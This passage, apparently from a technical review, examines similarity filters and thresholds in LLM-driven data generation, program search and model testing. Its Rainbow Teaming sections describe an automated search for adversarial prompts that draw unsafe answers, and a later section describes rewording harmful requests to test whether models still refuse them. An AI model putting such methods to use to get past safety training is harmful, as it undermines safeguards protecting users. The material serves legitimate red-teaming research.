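Amballa and colleagues also tested the data as training material. They generated 1,000 grade-school mathematics questions with VOYAGER and 1,000 with a baseline that used no filter, and had GPT-4 answer them. They trained two of Google's small Gemma models on each set and tested the models on GSM8K, a standard collection of such problems.

| Training questions | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
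|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from the baseline | 13.1% | 35.7% |
| 1,000 from VOYAGER | 16.4% | 45.7% |
| 500 from VOYAGER | 12.9% | 42.8% |

For the larger model, training on 500 varied questions worked better than training on 1,000 repetitive ones. This is the strongest evidence that VOYAGER's variety is useful, because the GSM8K problems are unrelated to its similarity score. But the baseline was weak. The topics-first method also produced far more varied mathematics questions than the plain prompt, and a model trained on them might have improved almost as much.

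Training also benefits from a different kind of variety than testing does. A model can learn from a question it already answers correctly, but a tester gains little from another input that the system handles in the same way. *Prismatic Synthesis* measures variety with G-Vendi, a score that takes the model into account by applying the entropy calculation to loss gradients, which show how each example would change the model's parameters during training. In experiments that controlled for the amount and quality of data, G-Vendi correlated strongly (about 0.9) with performance on unfamiliar benchmarks and consistently predicted it better than heuristic diversity measures did. Two questions with very different wording can have similar gradients if they teach the model the same thing, and VOYAGER's text-based score could miss this redundancy.

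## Rainbow Teaming and ShinkaEvolve: what changes when the filter is removed

Rainbow Teaming and ShinkaEvolve, unlike VOYAGER, tested their searches with and without a similarity filter, as Qu and colleagues did with DRAFT. However, Rainbow Teaming filters test inputs by their wording rather than their embeddings, and ShinkaEvolve uses embeddings to filter computer programs rather than test queries.

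### Rainbow Teaming's grid of prompts

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) describes a search for adversarial prompts, which are inputs that lead a model to give unsafe answers. The search keeps its prompts in an archive, a grid of ten risk categories by ten prompt styles. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt, and the search fills the cells and improves the prompts in them.

1. The program picks a parent prompt at random from the archive. It also picks a cell for the new candidate, favouring cells whose current prompts work poorly.
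2. The generator, Llama 2 70B, rewrites the parent to fit the cell's risk category and then its style.
3. The filter compares the candidate with its parent and discards it if the two are too similar.
4. The system under test answers the candidate.
5. A language model judge compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell. The prompt that drew the less safe answer gets the cell.

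The filter uses BLEU, the measure of word overlap that also appears in DRAFT's stopping rule. In its usual form,

BLEU = b × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4),

where pₙ is the share of the candidate's n-word sequences that also occur in the parent, and b is a penalty for candidates shorter than the parent. If the candidate is at least as long, b is 1.

An example shows how this differs from comparing embeddings. Suppose the parent is "Where can I park near the station tonight" and the candidate replaces "station" with "museum". The four shares are 7/8, 5/7, 4/6 and 3/5, which gives a BLEU score of 0.71. With a cutoff of 0.6, the filter rejects the candidate even though it is about a different place. "Is there parking close to the station this evening" means the same as the parent but shares no three-word sequence with it, so it scores 0 and passes. An encoder would probably give both candidates high scores.

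The filter also compares each candidate only with its parent, whereas the basic loop compares it with the whole archive. Two rewrites of the same parent can therefore both pass and still be nearly identical.

### One prompt in many cells

Without the filter, a single effective prompt can spread across the grid. The program chooses a cell for each new prompt before the generator writes the prompt, and no later step checks that the two match. The categories also overlap, so one prompt may plausibly belong to several. Because the judge compares only the answers, a near-copy of the parent is likely to draw a similarly unsafe answer and win its new cell. Each copy makes further copies more likely. If versions of one prompt fill 20 of the 100 cells, a fifth of later iterations will start from one of them.

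Samvelyan and colleagues measured the filter's effect by running the search three times with it and three times without it. At a cutoff of 0.6, the filter discarded about 24% of the candidates. The table gives averages with standard errors. On the last four measures, lower values mean more variety.

| Measure | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 0.92 ± 0.01 | 0.99 ± 0.01 |
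| Self-BLEU (overlap in short word sequences) | 0.42 ± 0.01 | 0.79 ± 0.04 |
| ROUGE-L (longest run of words in common, allowing gaps) | 0.15 ± 0.01 | 0.39 ± 0.06 |
| BERTScore (similarity of word embeddings) | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 0.83 ± 0.02 |
| Compression ratio (how far repetition lets a file shrink) | 3.10 ± 0.04 | 6.35 ± 0.65 |

The filtered archives were much more varied and slightly less effective. Self-BLEU exaggerates the gain in variety because the filter rejects candidates using nearly the same measure. ROUGE-L also counts shared words. The compression ratio, which is a little more independent of the filter, roughly doubled without it. BERTScore, which comes closest to measuring meaning, changed least in proportion. The change is still about four times its standard error, but BERTScore tends to stay within a narrow range, so it is hard to say how much variety of meaning the filter added.

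The attack success rate is the share of archived prompts that draw an answer GPT-4 judges unsafe. A prompt that is copied into 20 cells and works in all of them counts as 20 successes. The unfiltered archives may therefore contain fewer distinct working prompts than the filtered ones, despite their higher score. Samvelyan and colleagues point out that near-copies can help reveal a weakness that doesn't depend on the risk category, although these copies all reveal the same weakness.

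GPT-4's verdict also does not account for a prompt's category. In other experiments, Rainbow Teaming uses a stricter measure, based on the safety classifier Llama Guard, that counts a success only if the answer is unsafe in the way the cell specifies. The paper does not report this measure for the ablation. If copies often ended up in the wrong cells, the stricter measure would have reduced the unfiltered archives' lead.

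The filtered search may also have lost some effectiveness because it tried fewer prompts. In the pseudocode in Samvelyan's thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a rejection ends the iteration without a second attempt. The main experiments ran for 2,000 iterations. If the ablation did too, about 1,520 candidates would have reached the system under test with the filter and 2,000 without it.

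### ShinkaEvolve's check on new programs

Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) tested ShinkaEvolve, a method that searches for better programs, on circle packing. In this task, a program must place 26 non-overlapping circles inside a unit square, and its score is the sum of their radii. With a budget of 150 programs, the search reached about 2.636.

In each round, a language model rewrites an earlier program or combines two of them. An encoder (text-embedding-3-small for circle packing) embeds the part of the code that the model is allowed to change. The filter works as in the basic loop, with a threshold of 0.95, but compares the new program only with others in the same subpopulation. The search keeps two subpopulations, which evolve separately. An optional language model judge can overrule a rejection if it rates the new program as meaningfully different.

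The check happens before the program runs, so each rejection saves an evaluation. This matters most when evaluations take a lot of compute. In another of the team's tasks, evaluating one candidate meant training a small language model on two billion tokens.

Lange and colleagues compared three versions of the search on circle packing: one without the filter, one with it, and one with both the filter and the judge. The budget was presumably the same 150 programs. They call the gain from the filter "substantial" and the further gain from the judge "marginal". They plot the results as curves, but their discussion doesn't give the size of the gaps or the number of runs. The number of runs matters because a lucky early program can become the parent of many later ones, so single runs could differ widely by chance.

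The comparison also depends on whether rejected programs count towards the budget of 150. If they don't, the filtered version can write more programs than the unfiltered one and run only the more distinctive ones. That is fair when running programs is the main expense, but less fair when most of the money goes to the language model that writes them.

ShinkaEvolve consults the judge only about programs above the similarity threshold, so the judge can accept a program that the filter flagged but can't reject one that passed. In Automated Capability Discovery, the judge evaluates every finished candidate. The marginal gain from adding ShinkaEvolve's judge suggests that accepting flagged programs was rarely worthwhile, but it doesn't show whether programs below 0.95 included repeats that a judge would have caught. Lange and colleagues conclude that embedding similarity is already an effective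 proxy for novelty, which is a stronger claim than this comparison supports.

*ShinkaEvolve* reports switching the filter off for a set of competitive programming problems, where the new programs often stayed close to the ones they started from. A filter might have pushed the search farther away, but the paper reports no filtered run on those problems. The released software is also more lenient by default than the circle-packing experiment. Its documentation, *Automated Scientific Evolution*, lists a default threshold of 0.99 and no judge.

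### A wider test with mixed results

About a year later, Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, tested similar filters on five tasks, including circle packing. They built 12 simple search methods by combining four ways of prompting for a new candidate with three ways of choosing its parents. They ran each method without a filter, with a similarity threshold of 0.95 or 0.8, with a judge added at each threshold, and with a rule that removes only exact duplicates.

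The table shows the circle-packing scores for three generators. Each figure is the average of the best scores from the 12 methods, with a 95% confidence interval.

| Filter | Qwen 3.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.95 ± 0.35 | 1.58 ± 0.31 | 2.44 ± 0.08 |
| 0.95 | 1.96 ± 0.38 | 1.84 ± 0.37 | 2.19 ± 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 1.76 ± 0.39 | 1.73 ± 0.36 | 2.34 ± 0.26 |
| 0.95 with judge | 1.84 ± 0.43 | 1.69 ± 0.32 | 2.33 ± 0.23 |
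| 0.8 with judge | 1.94 ± 0.42 | 1.79 ± 0.40 | 2.26 ± 0.30 |
| Exact duplicates only | 2.21 ± 0.23 | 1.44 ± 0.38 | 2.04 ± 0.44 |

(The paper calls the score a sum of diameters, but the values are evidently sums of radii, since diameters would give about 5.3 for the best arrangement.)

At ShinkaEvolve's threshold of 0.95, the filter made almost no difference with Qwen, raised the average with Gemini and lowered it with GPT-OSS. The intervals overlap in every case. Comparing each method with its own filtered version would have been more precise, because differences in quality between methods widen the intervals. Adding the judge raised the average in three of six comparisons and lowered it in the other three.

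Across all 13 combinations of task and generator, the 0.95 filter without a judge improved the average score in five, worsened it in five and left it unchanged in three. One of the clearest effects was a harmful one, on the problem of finding the shortest route through 100 cities. Gemini 3.5 Flash's average route grew from 1,719 to 1,777 with the filter, and the intervals don't overlap. GPT-OSS's average route on the same problem shrank from 5,399 to 4,162, but the intervals are wide enough for that to be chance.

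The filters generally increased variety, which Sakarvadia and colleagues measured as one minus the average cosine similarity between all pairs of candidates. On a scheduling task with Gemini 3.7 Flash, variety rose from 0.02 without a filter to 0.05 at a threshold of 0.95 and 0.13 at 0.8. The best schedules cost $91.94, $95.79 and $91.68 respectively, so even the largest increase in variety brought almost no improvement. Circle packing is a weaker test of whether variety helps because the 0.95 filter barely changed variety there. With GPT-OSS, for example, it was 0.26 both with and without the filter.

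These results don't support a general claim that filtering improves a search, but they don't directly repeat the ShinkaEvolve ablation. Sakarvadia and colleagues used a different encoder for code, so a threshold of 0.95 may be stricter or more lenient than it was in ShinkaEvolve. They also limited each run by the number of tokens the language model processed, so candidates that the filter rejects still count toward the limit.

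The biggest difference is that the filter in the later experiments acts after a candidate has run, so a rejection saves no evaluation. A rejection can also block progress, because it keeps the candidate out of the population of up to 15 possible parents. For example, if the filter rejects a slightly changed, higher-scoring version of the best program as a near-copy, the new score still counts towards the result, but the search can't build on that version.

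Sakarvadia and colleagues also ran ShinkaEvolve with its filter and judge on. With each of the three generators, it scored between 2.43 and 2.49 on circle packing, better than the average of the simple methods. They did not run it without the filter, so its good scores could come from other parts of the system.

The quality of the first 15 candidates did predict a good final score. The team therefore recommends using part of the budget for independent attempts and starting the search from the best of them. Choosing this starting group purely by score usually worked well but sometimes filled it with near-copies. A light filter with a threshold of 0.98 was enough to prevent that. Stricter thresholds brought in weaker candidates and led to lower final scores.

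### What the ablations leave unmeasured

Rainbow Teaming's ablation gives good evidence that a filter makes a set of test inputs more varied in wording. The ShinkaEvolve ablation and its follow-up measure the best score a search reaches. A search for programs succeeds if it finds one excellent solution, but a tester needs many inputs that each reveal something new about the system under test. Two very different programs may also produce the same arrangement of circles. None of these experiments compared behavioural coverage with and without the filter.

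In a separate experiment, Samvelyan and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts aimed at 100 kinds of harmful behaviour from a public benchmark. By Llama Guard's classification, Rainbow Teaming triggered 41 of the 100, while a rival method called PAIR triggered 11 with the same generator and 2,000 prompts. By the benchmark's own classifier, the counts were seven and one, respectively. The paper doesn't report a run of Rainbow Teaming without its filter, so these results don't show whether the filter helps to reach more kinds of behaviour.

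Another Rainbow Teaming experiment suggests that even filtered archives miss many weaknesses. Rainbow Teaming trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse the prompts from 12 archives. The attack success rate on prompts from three held-out archives fell from 92% to 0.3%, but a new search against the retrained model reached 39%. The held-out archives probably had much the same gaps as the other 12, so they could not reveal the weaknesses that remained.

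## What a similarity threshold means and how to choose one

The ablations in DRAFT, Rainbow Teaming and ShinkaEvolve each compared one threshold with no filter, so they don't show whether those thresholds were strict or lenient. Depending on the encoder, two sentences with a similarity of 0.8 can say nearly the same thing or be almost unrelated.

### The thresholds in use

| System | Encoder or measure | Text compared | Cutoff | Reason or test |
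|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAFT | text-embedding-ada-002 | Query, without the tool's parameters | Similarity 0.9 | No reason given; compared with no filter |
| STELLAR-D, duplicates | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Written request | Similarity 0.8 | Default from a software guide |
| STELLAR-D, archive | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Written request | Distance 0.2 | Trials of values from 0 to 1 |
| Automated Capability Discovery | text-embedding-3-small | Six-field task summary | None | A language model judges the five nearest |
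| VOYAGER | Embedding distance and shared words | Whole example | Minimum gain in volume | Sample of the generator's output |
| Rainbow Teaming | BLEU | Candidate and its parent | BLEU 0.6 | Compared with no filter |
| ShinkaEvolve | text-embedding-3-small | Editable part of a program | Similarity 0.95 | Compared with no filter |

Sorokin and colleagues applied the same duplicate threshold, borrowed from LlamaIndex, to harmful questions, navigation requests and car commands. A car command concerns at most three of nine vehicle functions, so even commands for different actions share many words. The threshold is therefore probably stricter for car commands than for harmful questions, which cover 13 categories. Two of these researchers used a threshold of 0.95 with the same encoder when they organized the DeepTest competition.

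### What 0.8 means with six encoders

*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six encoders on the STS Benchmark, a collection of sentence pairs that people rated for similarity from 0 to 5. The paper rescaled the ratings to 0–1, the range where most cosine scores fall.

The encoders' similarity rankings largely matched people's, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.86, but the same cosine score corresponded to very different human ratings depending on the encoder. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had average human ratings of 0.70 to 0.76 with three of the encoders, including STELLAR-D's all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The average was 0.63 with bge-base and only about 0.2 with e5-base and gte-base.

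People rated 24.5% of the 1,379 test pairs at 0.8 or higher for similarity. A novelty filter that treats pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 as repeats would flag 17.5% of them with all-mpnet-base-v2 and 84.5% with gte-base.

### Converting scores to a common scale

Tacheny's remedy is to convert each encoder's cosine into the rating that people would be expected to give. This needs a separate function for each encoder, which Tacheny fitted on 5,749 rated pairs and tested on the other 1,379. The functions never reverse the order of two scores. Tacheny tried three kinds:

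- A sigmoid, g(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(as + b))), turns the cosine s into a rating along an S-shaped curve. The number a sets how steep the curve is, and b shifts it.
- Beta calibration has three adjustable numbers, so the curve can rise at different rates near the top and the bottom.
- Isotonic regression fits a staircase that never steps down.

The table shows precision at a threshold of 0.8, meaning the share of pairs scoring at least 0.8 that people also rated at least 0.8. The last column gives the range across the three functions.

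| Encoder | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| paraphrase-mpnet-base-v2 | 67.2% | 78.9–83.2% |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 63.9% | 84.9–85.0% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 73.4% | 78.9–80.6% |
| bge-base | 52.3% | 83.1–84.9% |
| e5-base | 29.6% | 83.1–85.9% |
| gte-base | 29.0% | 78.9–82.8% |

After calibration, the same threshold gave similar precision with every encoder. The choice of calibration function mattered little except at the top of the scale. With the sigmoid, no test pair reached 0.9, so a novelty filter with that threshold would have rejected nothing.

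Calibrating an encoder's scores with a strictly increasing function keeps pairs in the same order, so any threshold on the new scale selects the same pairs as some threshold on the old one. The higher precision therefore comes from effectively moving the cutoff, not from the encoder getting better at telling similar pairs from dissimilar ones. A team that uses only one encoder can choose a cutoff on the original scores. Calibration helps when a team changes encoders or wants to reuse a published threshold, but it can't remove every disagreement, because any two of the encoders ranked 8% to 15% of comparisons in opposite orders.

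Precision also measures only one kind of error. Tacheny does not report how many similar pairs scored below the threshold. In a novelty filter, those pairs would be the repeats that the filter fails to remove.

The converted scores also depend on who rated the pairs and how. Tacheny applied the same functions to two other datasets, SICK-R and STR-2022, whose raters had judged how related the sentences were rather than how similar. The converted scores were too low for every encoder. For all-MiniLM-L6-v2, calibration widened the average gap between scores and ratings from about 0.05 to 0.09 on SICK-R and to 0.14 on STR-2022. The encoders' scores were still much closer to one another than before calibration. A tester could use such a scale to carry a threshold from one encoder to another, but the scale does not show how similar two test queries must be to count as repeats.

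### Why unrelated texts can score high

Many encoders produce embeddings that crowd into a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. Even unrelated texts then have embeddings that point in roughly the same direction, so their cosine is well above 0. It would be near 0 if embeddings were spread evenly across all directions.

A simplified model shows the effect on a threshold. Suppose every embedding has length 1 and consists of a part common to all texts and a part of its own, at right angles to each other. If the common part makes up a share m of the squared length, and the individual parts of two texts have a cosine of c, the two embeddings have a cosine of

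m + (1 − m)c.

Two texts with c = 0.5 score 0.51 with an encoder whose m is 0.02, and 0.85 with one whose m is 0.70. A filter with a threshold of 0.8 would accept the second text with the first encoder and reject it with the other, although c is the same in both cases.

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured 19 encoders on seven datasets. For six of the encoders, the table gives the average cosine between random pairs of texts and the share of the variance among embeddings that lies in the most variable coordinate.

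| Encoder | Average cosine of random pairs | Variance in one coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.018 | 0.4% |
| BGE-base | 0.316 | 0.3% |
| BERT-base | 0.549 | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 15.0% |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41.1% |

The two columns show different problems. E5-large gives unrelated texts high scores, but no single coordinate dominates, and a higher threshold can compensate. With GPT-2, one coordinate out of 768 accounts for so much of the variance that cosine barely distinguishes one pair from another. This makes the ranking of pairs poor, so no threshold works well.

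Parupudi compared cosine with 18 other measures that need no training. On the ten encoders with less than 1% of their variance in one coordinate, the best alternative improved the rank correlation with human labels by only 0.001 on average. On the other nine, it improved the correlation by 0.055. Most of those nine are general language models not trained to produce comparable embeddings.

To test the explanation, Parupudi removed the ten directions with the most variance. On the nine concentrated encoders, cosine's average correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.42, and the alternatives' advantage over cosine shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%. This is good evidence that a few dominant directions cause cosine's weaker performance on these encoders, though removing them also removes any other information they carry. On the ten evenly spread encoders, removing the highest-variance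 directions made cosine perform slightly worse.

For most novelty filters, cosine is a reasonable measure as long as the encoder was trained for comparing texts. A team that takes embeddings from a general language model should check their spread first. Parupudi's random pairs came from a mixture of datasets. Queries written for a single application are more alike and will usually score higher, so a tester should measure the average similarity between random pairs of the generator's own queries.

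### How strict is DRAFT's 0.9?

Neither study includes text-embedding-ada-002, the encoder that DRAFT uses. A personal blog post, *Embeddings similarity threshold*, gives a rough guide to thresholds for it. The words "apple", "orange", "Facebook", "Jamaica" and "Australia" had an average similarity of about 0.85 with ada-002 and 0.43 with OpenAI's newer encoders. The post suggests thresholds of 0.85 for ada-002 and 0.45 for the newer encoders.

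Five words make only ten pairs, and single words may behave differently from full queries. If unrelated queries did score 0.85, DRAFT's threshold of 0.9 would be strict under the simplified model above, because two queries would reach it once their individual parts had a cosine of only 0.33. If unrelated queries scored 0.5, the individual parts would need a cosine of 0.8.

In DRAFT's published run, however, the fifth query is worded much like the fourth, even though the filter that Qu and colleagues describe should have kept every query's similarity to the earlier ones at 0.9 or below. Either 0.9 is lenient for queries like these, or the run did not follow the published algorithm. Embedding the five queries with ada-002 would largely settle the question.

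### One encoder and two opposite uses of 0.8

*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) used STELLAR-D's encoder and almost the same threshold for the opposite purpose. It tested whether Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 would still refuse harmful requests after a change of wording. A program altered 97 requests by swapping words for synonyms, adding or deleting words, and paraphrasing whole sentences. One change added "quietly" to a request for ways to filter out job applicants by gender.

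The program discarded a reworded request if its similarity to the original was below 0.80, because the meaning might have changed. The final test set required at least 0.85. A second check discarded requests whose character-level similarity to the original was above 0.95. Together, the checks favored requests with nearly the same meaning but noticeably different wording.

STELLAR-D would remove most of these requests as duplicates. Both rules are reasonable because the tests have different goals. In a robustness test, the tester already knows what the request means and wants to see whether different wording changes the response. In an exploration run, a rewording uses up a test that could have gone to a new request.

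In Tacheny's data, about 36% of the pairs that scored at least 0.8 with this encoder had human ratings below 0.8. A filter like STELLAR-D's could therefore reject quite a few requests that differ in meaning, and a rule like the one Moshood and colleagues used could accept rewordings whose meaning has changed. The risk is probably smaller for rewordings, since most start from small edits to a single sentence.

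Moshood and colleagues checked by hand 312 cases in which, according to automated judges, a model refused the original request but complied with the reworded one. The reviewers confirmed only 19. A case could fail the review because the rewording had changed the harmful intent or because the judges had misread the response. The counts don't separate these two causes, so they can't show how well the similarity rule worked.

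Moshood and colleagues made one exception to the rule. They did not apply the similarity check to changes that replaced the group a request targeted, such as one religion with another, because a new group can lower the score even if the requested action is the same. They also used the same encoder to find relevant sections in the models' safety documents, with thresholds of 0.45 and 0.33, which they set after looking at the results.

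### Choosing a threshold from labelled pairs

A tester can choose a threshold with a small pilot run and some labelling by hand.

1. Run the generator without a filter until it has written about as many inputs as the finished archive will hold.
2. Pair each input with its most similar earlier input. The filter acts on this comparison, whereas random pairs would mostly be too far apart to help.
3. Pick about 100 pairs from across the range of scores. If some ranges are over-represented, weight the counts to match the pilot run.
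4. Ask two people to label each pair without seeing its score. They should decide whether the second input tests anything that the first does not.
5. At several cutoffs, count the missed repeats, which are repeats at or below the cutoff, and the lost tests, which are different tests above it.
6. Multiply each count by the cost of that error, add the results, and choose the cutoff with the lowest total.

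The labelling question has to match the purpose of the test. A polite request and its slangy version may count as repeats in an exploration run, but they are separate cases in a robustness test.

In this invented example, labellers examine 100 pairs from the pilot run of a car assistant and find that 40 are repeats and 60 are pairs of different tests. The last three columns show the total cost under three assumptions.

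| Cutoff | Missed repeats | Lost tests | Errors cost the same | Lost test costs 3 times as much | Missed repeat costs 4 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3 of 40 (8%) | 20 of 60 (33%) | 23 | 63 | **32** |
| 0.85 | 8 of 40 (20%) | 10 of 60 (17%) | **18** | 38 | 42 |
| 0.90 | 16 of 40 (40%) | 4 of 60 (7%) | 20 | **28** | 68 |
| 0.95 | 28 of 40 (70%) | 1 of 60 (2%) | 29 | 31 | 113 |
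| No filter | 40 of 40 (100%) | 0 of 60 (0%) | 40 | 40 | 160 |

If a missed repeat and a lost test are equally bad, 0.85 is the best of these cutoffs. Lowering it to 0.80 would catch five more repeats but lose ten more tests. If tests take little time or money to run and a lost one might have exposed a dangerous failure, 0.90 is better. If a specialist has to review every result, repeats waste the specialist's time and 0.80 is best, though lower values are also worth trying. If a lost test is more than 12 times as bad as a missed repeat, using no filter is best.

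With samples this small, the difference between 0.85 and 0.90 in the equal-cost column means little. Four lost tests out of 60 is 7%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 16%. The tester should check the chosen cutoff on fresh pairs, because the best of several cutoffs on one sample tends to look better than it is. The tester should also choose again if the encoder, the generator or the type of query changes, or if the archive grows much larger than it was in the pilot run.

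A single cutoff may not suit the whole archive. Tacheny mentions a system that reuses stored chatbot answers and learns a separate threshold for each stored prompt. A novelty filter could similarly use a higher cutoff for car commands, where small differences matter, than for open-ended questions. This would need labelled pairs for each type of query.

### Choosing a threshold without labels

The simplest method without labels is to score random pairs of queries from the pilot run and set the cutoff at, say, the score that only 1% of those pairs exceed. This adjusts for an encoder that scores everything high and for queries that share a topic. However, it flags 1% of the pairs no matter how often the generator repeats itself.

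Another option is to have a language model reword 100 queries and measure how similar each new version is to its original. The scores show roughly where simple rewordings fall, but not how many different tests a cutoff based on them would reject.

Talukder, Alam and Azim (2026) proposed plateau calibration in *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software*. They wanted to find functions that could be reused between programs for devices such as microwave ovens and water heaters. For each encoder, they tried 200 thresholds and, at each one, counted the pairs of functions that met the similarity threshold and passed compatibility checks, such as using the same hardware and taking the same number of inputs. They chose the highest threshold that gave the maximum count.

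The resulting thresholds ranged from 0.528 for MPNet to 0.915 for E5-small, which again shows that one threshold can't work for every encoder. Talukder and colleagues' explanation of the method contradicts their formula. They describe a count that rises, levels off and then falls as the threshold increases, but under the formula the count can only stay level or fall, because raising the threshold never adds a pair.

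At the lowest threshold, the formula counts every pair that passes the checks. The checks don't use the embeddings, so the maximum count should be the same for all eight encoders. The published counts vary from 8 to 23, so the program must have calculated something other than this formula. The formula as written puts the threshold just below the score of the least similar pair that passes the checks, so a single unusual pair can determine it.

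The method also needs a substitute for human labels, which the compatibility checks provide. For tool queries, a comparable check might test whether two queries lead to the same call with the same parameters. But a tester with such a check can use it directly to find repeated calls.

### Which studies tried several thresholds

Sorokin and colleagues tried several archive distances for each of their case studies but describe no such trials for the duplicate threshold of 0.8. In the follow-up to ShinkaEvolve, Sakarvadia and colleagues compared thresholds of 0.95 and 0.8 and found that neither was consistently better.

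Moshood and colleagues give the most detailed account of a threshold sweep, though they measured differences in wording instead of embedding similarity. They required each reworded request to differ from the original, and from the other versions they had kept, by a minimum share of its words. Raising that minimum from 0.20 to 0.60 reduced the requests kept from 11,081, based on all 97 originals, to 205, based on 48.

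The threshold of 0.40 kept 1,849 requests based on 87 originals, which made the test affordable while keeping most of the original requests in it. It was chosen before the requests were sent to either model, so the sweep can't show which value would have exposed the most failures.

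## What happens after a rejection

The threshold determines how many candidates a filter rejects. The system's response to a rejection affects how much extra work each rejection causes and how likely the next candidate is to be better.

| System | Response to a rejection | What changes before the next attempt | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAFT | Reflect and write another query | The generator's view of what overlapped | None in the published algorithm |
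| STELLAR-D | Apply crossover and mutation again | The features of the test | Two hours for the whole run |
| Automated Capability Discovery | Discard the task and move on | The archived tasks in the generator's prompt | 5,000 generations for the whole run |
| VOYAGER | Rewrite the prompt | The prompt | 200 rounds for the whole run |
| ShinkaEvolve | Write another program | Possibly the model, its temperature and the parent program | Three attempts in two experiments |

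A retry helps only if something changes between attempts. STELLAR-D's generator runs at temperature 0 on the harmful-content task, so reusing the same features would produce nearly the same request. Changing the features avoids this, but the changes are small. Sorokin and colleagues mutate each of the 13 navigation features with a probability of 0.07, so mutation changes fewer than one feature on average. In about 39% of cases it changes none, and any difference must come from crossover. Even when a feature changes, it may only be the politeness of the request.

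ShinkaEvolve picks a language model from a pool and a temperature of 0, 0.5 or 1.0 for each new program. If it picks again for each retry, its attempts will vary more than repeated calls with one model and temperature. Lange and colleagues allowed three attempts in their experiments on mathematical reasoning and on training language models, and their released software also defaults to three. They list the limit for circle packing, the task in their ablation, as "None", which could mean unlimited retries or no retries.

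### Reflecting on a number

DRAFT's self-reflection comes from *Reflexion* (2023), in which Noah Shinn and colleagues had language models learn from failed attempts without retraining. The model tries a task, receives feedback, writes down what went wrong, and reads that note before trying again. In programming, the feedback can be a failed test, which shows where the code gave a wrong result.

When a novelty filter rejects a query, it returns only a similarity score and perhaps the closest earlier query. A score of 0.93 doesn't show whether the overlap is in topic, phrasing or sentence structure, so the generator has to guess which change would lower the score. Changing the subject might lower it, but so might adding an irrelevant detail.

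Qu and colleagues describe numerical scores as coarse feedback and cite research in which self-correction without outside feedback helped little or made results worse. For this reason, DRAFT's Analyzer gives the Rewriter written comments, but the filter gives the Explorer none.

ShinkaEvolve and Automated Capability Discovery also borrow from *Reflexion*, but use it to correct concrete problems. ShinkaEvolve describes returning error messages when an edit to a program is invalid, not when the program is too similar to earlier ones. In Automated Capability Discovery, the model reflects on errors and difficulty before the filter is applied.

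VOYAGER provides some evidence that feedback works better than plain resampling. Amballa and colleagues generated sentences about sports with and without prompt rewriting. Without rewriting, the prompt stayed the same, and batches differed only because of random sampling. They limited the version with rewriting to one prompt at a time to keep the comparison fair. For a dataset of the same size, the fixed prompt led to a much higher rejection rate and many more rounds.

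This is encouraging, but it covers only one task, and rewriting a prompt differs from DRAFT's reflection. VOYAGER's critic can look for a pattern across up to ten rejected candidates, while DRAFT's Explorer reflects on one.

Fewer rounds don't necessarily mean fewer model calls. Rewriting the prompt adds two calls to a batch that would otherwise need one, so it saves calls only if it more than triples the acceptance rate. VOYAGER accepted about 35% of its conversations in the main experiments, so rewriting saved calls there only if a fixed prompt's acceptance rate would have been below about 12%.

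### What a retry costs

Suppose each attempt passes with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that attempt k is the first to pass is (1 − p)^(k−1) p, and the average number of attempts per accepted query is 1/p. The chance that all K attempts fail is (1 − p)^K.

| Acceptance rate | Average attempts per accepted query | Three all fail | Five all fail | Ten all fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
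| 50% | 2 | 13% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 5 | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 10% | 10 | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 5% | 20 | 86% | 77% | 60% |

Late in Automated Capability Discovery's main run, when the acceptance rate was about 20%, each accepted task cost Lu and colleagues about 45 cents, compared with an average of 34 cents over the whole run.

A retry limit caps the number of attempts at any one query and frees the remaining budget for a tool or prompt with a higher acceptance rate. It doesn't reduce the average number of attempts per accepted query. At an acceptance rate of 20% and a limit of five, the generator makes 3.36 attempts on average and succeeds 67% of the time, which is five attempts per accepted query, the same as with no limit.

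If reflection takes a separate call, each retry uses two calls instead of one, so reflection saves calls only if it more than doubles the chance that a retry passes. For example, if 20% of retries pass without reflection, more than 40% would have to pass with it.

The number of retries worth paying for also depends on the cost of running a test. Let g be the cost of writing a candidate, r the cost of running it, and p the share of candidates that are new. If the filter makes no mistakes, each new test costs

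(g + r)/p without the filter, and g/p + r with it.

The filter therefore saves r(1 − p)/p per new test, which is the cost of four runs at p = 0.2. Many retries would be worthwhile in a task like ShinkaEvolve's language-model training, where every run is expensive. If the system under test is free and instant, and nobody has to review the results, the tester might as well run the repeats.

### Why repeated attempts keep failing

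Real attempts are not independent, because the same model usually works from much the same prompt. Some tools are also harder to write new queries for than others. Suppose the acceptance rate is 35% for half of a tester's tools and 5% for the other half. The average is still 20%, but the chance that five attempts on a randomly chosen tool all fail rises from 33% to 44%. Getting one accepted query for each tool takes an average of 11.4 attempts per tool instead of five, because the difficult tools take most of the attempts.

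The acceptance rate also tends to fall during a run. If the threshold is fixed and nothing leaves the archive, each new entry either raises a candidate's maximum similarity or leaves it unchanged. A rejected candidate will therefore be rejected again whenever the generator repeats it, and one that would have passed earlier may now fail. The acceptance rate can't recover unless the generator's output changes.

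For example, suppose a generator writes ten kinds of request equally often, and the filter accepts one of each kind. Collecting the first five kinds takes about 6.5 attempts on average. The other five take about 23 more, including ten for the last kind, and after that the filter rejects every request.

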